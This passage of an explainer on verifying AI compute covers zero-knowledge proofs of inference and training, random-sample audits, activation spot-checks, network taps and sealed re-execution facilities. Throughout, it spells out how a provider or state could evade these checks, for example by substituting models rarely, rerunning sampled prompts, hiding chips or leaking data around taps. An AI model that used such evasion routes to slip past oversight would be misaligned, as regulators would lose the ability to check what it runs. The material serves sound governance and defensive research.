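| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Newer, with 3.5 times the A100's cores | 0.48–0.75 ps |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | H100 | about 0.6 ps |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion active parameters | H100 | 0.56 ps |

Better hardware explains part of the improvement since zkLLM. The systems also prove somewhat different things. Sable reproduces every rounding step of the model exactly, while zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions. However, Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. Mixture-of-experts models are not always as quick to prove as Maverick. Sable's proofs for one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve's, partly because Sable's prover has to commit to all 30.5 billion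 weights, including those a token doesn't use.

Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, goes further in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, saying that with the company's technology "we can make sure that we only do good". Even instant proofs could not support this claim, because a proof can be valid even when the model is harmful.

At the research group FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers have been closing the gap between proving and inference over the past two years. The workshop's report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, a provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would need about 72,000 more to prove every reply with FlashProve, so the objection still holds for any scheme that requires a proof with each reply.

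### Proving a random sample

An auditor doesn't need a proof of every reply, as with the customer challenges that South and colleagues propose. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, and the auditor asks for proofs of one in 1,000, chosen at random. The proofs add about 7% to the cost of serving at an overhead of 72, and about 9% at an overhead of 94. If every request has 1,024 tokens, a single H100 could make the day's 1,000 proofs in 2.6 hours, but it would need 108 days to prove all million replies.

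If a provider uses another model, which gives different answers, for 1% of a million replies, and an auditor samples 0.1% of the replies, the chance that the sample misses all 10,000 substituted replies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. More generally, if k replies are substituted and the auditor samples a fraction q of all replies, the chance of missing every substitution is (1 − q)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−qk) when q is small. The auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one when qk is about 3.

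This is enough to deter a provider that substitutes models to save money. Replacing 1% of replies saves at most about 1% of the computing bill, so the provider has to replace many replies to gain much, and checking the sample will then almost certainly reveal the substitution.

Sampling is much less effective at catching rare substitutions. If the provider, or an attacker inside the company, uses another model for only 100 replies in the million, a 1-in-1,000 sample has a 90% chance of missing all of them. To have a 95% chance of catching one, the auditor would have to sample about 3% of all replies, and the proofs would then cost twice as much as the service. The objection about cost therefore still largely holds if the risk is that a few people are secretly using an unapproved model.

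The calculation also holds only if the provider commits to all its prompts and replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, for example by publishing a hash of the day's complete log. Without that commitment, the provider could rerun the selected prompts on the approved model and submit the new replies. To keep the sample unpredictable, the auditor can use public random numbers that appear only after the provider publishes the hash.

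A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could claim a technical fault whenever the auditor picks a reply from a substituted model. This is a problem for FlashProve, which can't prove requests longer than 1,024 tokens. An auditor would have to exclude those requests, and the provider could then substitute models on them without risk of being caught.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

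Another way to reduce the cost is to check only part of each computation. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, published in March 2026, the provider runs the model and commits to all its activations, which are the numbers that the neurons compute. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its activation and those of the neurons that feed into it. If a is the neuron's activation, aᵢ are the activations that feed into it and wᵢ are the committed weights on those connections, the verifier checks that

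a = φ(Σ wᵢaᵢ),

where φ is the non-linear function. The verifier next picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random. But in their experiments, the differences between two models usually appeared only in the later layers, so a check on an early neuron would often pass even when the output came from the wrong model. Following a path from the output back to the input avoids this, because the path always includes the later layers and ends at an input that the provider can't change.

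The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, although the proofs are somewhat larger. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In these tests, it always distinguished models that behaved very differently. They also tried several ways of forging the activations, including adjusting them step by step until they fitted the desired output, and the method detected every forgery.

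These experiments are encouraging, but they don't rule out a cleverer forgery. The mathematical argument behind a zkSNARK covers every feasible way of cheating, while Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forging a convincing set of activations is hard. Their main guarantee also applies only to substitutes that behave substantially differently from the promised model. If a provider removed a model's safety training, that might change its answers to dangerous requests and almost nothing else, and the method might not detect the change on an ordinary request.

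The method also isn't zero-knowledge. Every check reveals some activations and weights, so each audit would disclose a little more of a model its owner wants to keep secret. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to add zero-knowledge and expect the result to remain much faster than existing full proofs.

Another version uses two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. Both run the model. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step on which they disagree, and checks only that step. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The referee does very little work, but the second server needs its own copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

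## The view that monitoring and re-execution should come first

Even if proofs took no computation to produce, they would give regulators only part of what they need to enforce compute governance rules, which regulate AI through the chips that train and run it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, also starting at 10²⁵, according to Quartz (2026). Training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both the EU and US rules relied on companies to report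 their own figures.

Ansari argues that training thresholds miss a growing part of what makes models capable, such as the extra computation a model uses while answering. Newer proposals therefore also cover what chips do after training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two approaches. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Training verification is harder, but it would let some training continue by checking that it stays within agreed limits.

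Under either approach, the verifier has to know how much training a company did, whether its chips are serving approved models or training new ones, and whether any chips are unaccounted for.

### Computation that nobody declares

Proofs can help verify declared training and declared inference, but they can't account for all the chips, because proving that one computation happened doesn't rule out others.

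Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and hides 1% of them. If each hidden chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 in a large training run, the 2,000 chips will pass 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days. The company could still supply valid proofs for everything the other 198,000 chips do.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this problem affects nearly every restriction on AI research, even those that don't mention computing power. For example, a company that has agreed to delay using a new model internally could run it on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power between uses, and third-party auditors to verify the reports.

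*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database in which a company logs the GPU-hours of every workload. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would be unreliable if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for their example, in which research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. But 6% of 200,000 chips is 12,000 chips, which could pass 10²⁵ operations in 24 days. This accounting therefore suits a rule about how companies divide their computing power better than it suits a ban on large training runs.

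### Taps and a sealed room

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* starts from the cables instead of the company's logs. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It assumes a treaty between two rival states with the best hackers in the world. The state that owns the chips may want to cheat secretly, and the state that checks them may want to steal the models.

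Cankaya thinks that totals, such as the share of computing power spent on training, reveal too little to enforce a list of approved models. The proposed system therefore records evidence of every workload and examines a sample:

1. Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers. They hash it and send the verifier only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
2. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed, air-gapped facility on its own site.
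3. At least three sets of computers run the claimed computation again. The owner trusts one set, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
4. If all three agree, the facility releases a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes it checked.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips. The owner sees an exact copy of whatever the taps send, so it can confirm that they send only hashes. A fibre splitter makes the copy. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Inside the facility, the processor that reruns the model never receives the owner's claimed result, so a compromised processor can't repeat it.

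The taps also catch some undeclared computation. If an unapproved model's output crosses a tapped cable, its hash enters the record, and the owner can't name an approved computation that produces the same data. The owner might try to send the output around the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to send. Text could still be sent at about 20 words a second, so the defence works much better against secret training than against a few secret queries to a model.

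Optionally, the verifier can fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. A server that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room left for a hidden model. The test takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, so the verifier can run it only occasionally.

None of this helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. Finding one takes other methods, such as inspections and satellite imagery. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty signed today would have to rely on those methods and shut data centres down, because the technical tools are not ready.

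### Re-execution, TEEs and proofs compared

Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's "tentative plan B". They would replace only the sealed facility, so the taps, the guards and the random sampling would stay. The owner would prove the sampled workloads instead of rerunning them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is another option. The report on *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern CPUs and some AI chips already include the necessary features.

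| | Re-execution | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | Its own computers, plus physical security | The chip's maker and supply chain | The cryptography and the verification code |
| Extra computing | At least one run per set of computers for each sample | No second run | About 72 to 94 times the original run for each sample, with FlashProve |
| Who handles the secret data | Computers in the sealed facility, including the verifier's | The protected part of the owner's chip | Only the owner |
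| Readiness | Many parts on sale, no complete system | On sale | Prototypes |

The choice depends partly on who is checking whom. A national regulator might accept a signature from a chip made by a domestic company. Cankaya doubts that rival states would, because each would suspect that the manufacturer couldn't resist pressure from its own government or a foreign one. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips built for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

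Secrecy is the best argument for proofs, because the verifier's computers never handle the owner's weights or customer data. In the sealed facility, computers that the verifier controls process both, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by faking a malfunction, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

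Cost is a weaker reason than it seems for putting proofs after monitoring and re-execution. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya also calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000, or 0.05%, could prove enough samples each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya based this on zkLLM's speed, and newer provers are much faster.

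Re-execution is more flexible than proofs. The sealed facility can run any program on the recorded data, including an AI inspector that looks for banned uses, and can reexamine old records when better software appears. Doing the same with proofs would require the owner to prove the inspector's computation too.

Re-execution isn't ready either. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps, but engineers still have to test whether redundant taps work against a hostile state. Cankaya also lists basic open questions, such as how to power the sealed facility securely. Ansari found that none of the twenty mechanisms reviewed was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys AI itself.

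### Why both methods need exact arithmetic

Re-execution works only if an honest rerun gives the same result as the original, and GPUs don't guarantee this. They round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Between 256 and 512, BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258.

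GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the real differences are much smaller. But a GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first or how many requests the GPU is handling. Even a tiny difference can change which word a language model chooses, and then the rest of the reply changes too.

If a verifier tolerates mismatches, the owner could run a slightly different model or hide messages in the output. But a verifier will accuse honest owners if it treats every mismatch as cheating, and Cankaya expects that such false alarms would quickly cause a treaty to collapse.

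In Cankaya's solution, the owner avoids operations whose order depends on timing. The owner also records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal service. With this record, a different type of computer can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, although the software is not yet optimised for speed.

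Proofs have a similar problem because most zkML systems prove an integer version of the model. If a tap recorded a reply from the floating-point version, the integer version in the proof might produce a different word, and so a different hash, even though the owner was honest. The owner must either serve the integer version to customers or reproduce the GPU's rounding inside the proof. Cankaya calls reproducing the rounding an open problem.

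### Proving a training run

Rounding matters even more in training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced and small differences can build up. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2026, agree that earlier proof systems are impractical for frontier training. But they argue that the fault lies in how those systems work, not in zero-knowledge proofs themselves. Their protocol combines proofs with monitoring:

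1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor picks random training examples, and the company proves that it ran one step on them correctly.
2. During training, taps hash the traffic between servers. Without this outside evidence, a company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened.
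3. At every step, the GPUs also hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The company publishes these hashes in a chain, so it can't change them later.
4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its matrices. The company reloads the weights for that step, runs it again and proves that the entries are correct and match the published hashes.

The proofs check the actual BF16 arithmetic. Special circuits split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction and reproduce the GPU's rounding, using about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so one lookup table can cover a whole activation function.

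Each proof can also carry a running count of operations. If F(t) is the total after step t, the proof shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + (operations in step t), and F(t) ≤ the declared limit.

A company that declared a limit of 10²⁵ could not produce a valid proof for a step that exceeded it. Such proofs would replace self-reporting for the declared run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. They contrast this with an overhead of about 500,000 times, a figure they take from a report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months.

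By the paper's formula, the special circuits take about one-eleventh as much work per checked operation as ordinary software inside the proof system. Most of the improvement, though, comes from checking a few thousand entries of each matrix instead of all of them. Checking 4,605 random entries leaves about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a matrix, but a 63% chance of missing one that affects one entry in 10,000.

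The 2 to 10% figure is also an extrapolation. Most of it comes from making training deterministic, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Frontier runs use thousands of GPUs and often split individual matrices between them. When matrices are split this way, the existing deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89%, and the proposed fix hasn't been built yet.

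It is one of the gaps behind the paper's thirteen open problems. The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to correct the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with a million or more parameters, and that they would have to redesign the protocol if it can't be done. They also cite earlier proofs of training for image models with tens of millions of parameters, so they presumably mean that nobody has done it in native number formats.

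The protocol doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. These are serious omissions, since many leading models are mixtures of experts and companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to improve them.

Undeclared computation remains a problem even if all of this works. The count of operations covers one declared run on one tapped cluster, so the company could train another model elsewhere. It could also do most of the training in secret and declare the result as its "starting weights", unless the auditor checks that those weights are random.

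*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, proves a committed model's score on a test, like the evaluation attestations that South and colleagues made with EZKL. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the commitment. Because the method doesn't prove the training process, the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using 512-token texts. Verification took less than half a second. These timings cover the model's main operations, measured separately, and not a complete proof.

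The system can't enforce a training threshold, even though its full name includes the phrase "proof of training". Two models with the same score would pass the same test even if one had used ten times as much computing power.

### What inference proofs could do for regulators

Razzaq lists two uses that Anthropic proposes for regulators: confirming that hardware is serving inference, and ensuring that companies serve only approved models. Constantin connects the second use to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier".

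To confirm that hardware is being used for inference, a regulator could compare the number of tokens a company proves it generated with the number its chips could have generated. If the chips can generate a million tokens a second and the company proves 900,000, up to 10% of their capacity could have gone to other work. But the maximum depends on the software and the length of the texts, so a company could hide spare capacity by understating it. A proof also doesn't identify the chips that produced the reply. FlashProve generates its proofs afterwards and can do so on a different GPU, so a company could prove replies produced in one building while it trains a new model in another.

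Genuine inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the company uses the best ones to improve it. An approved model could generate those answers with valid proofs of inference, and undeclared chips could then update the weights. To rule this out, the regulator would need a full count of the chips, plus either taps or memory tests.

Proofs are better suited to enforcing a list of approved models, at least for services with outside customers. If the regulator publishes the hashes of the approved weights, random challenges will probably expose a company that serves an unapproved model to many customers.

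The method is much weaker for models that a company uses internally, because its own staff have little reason to issue challenges and the company can leave the replies out of its log. A tap would record that traffic whether or not the company declared it. The company would then have to show that an approved model produced the recorded data, which it could do with a proof instead of letting the regulator's computers rerun the model.
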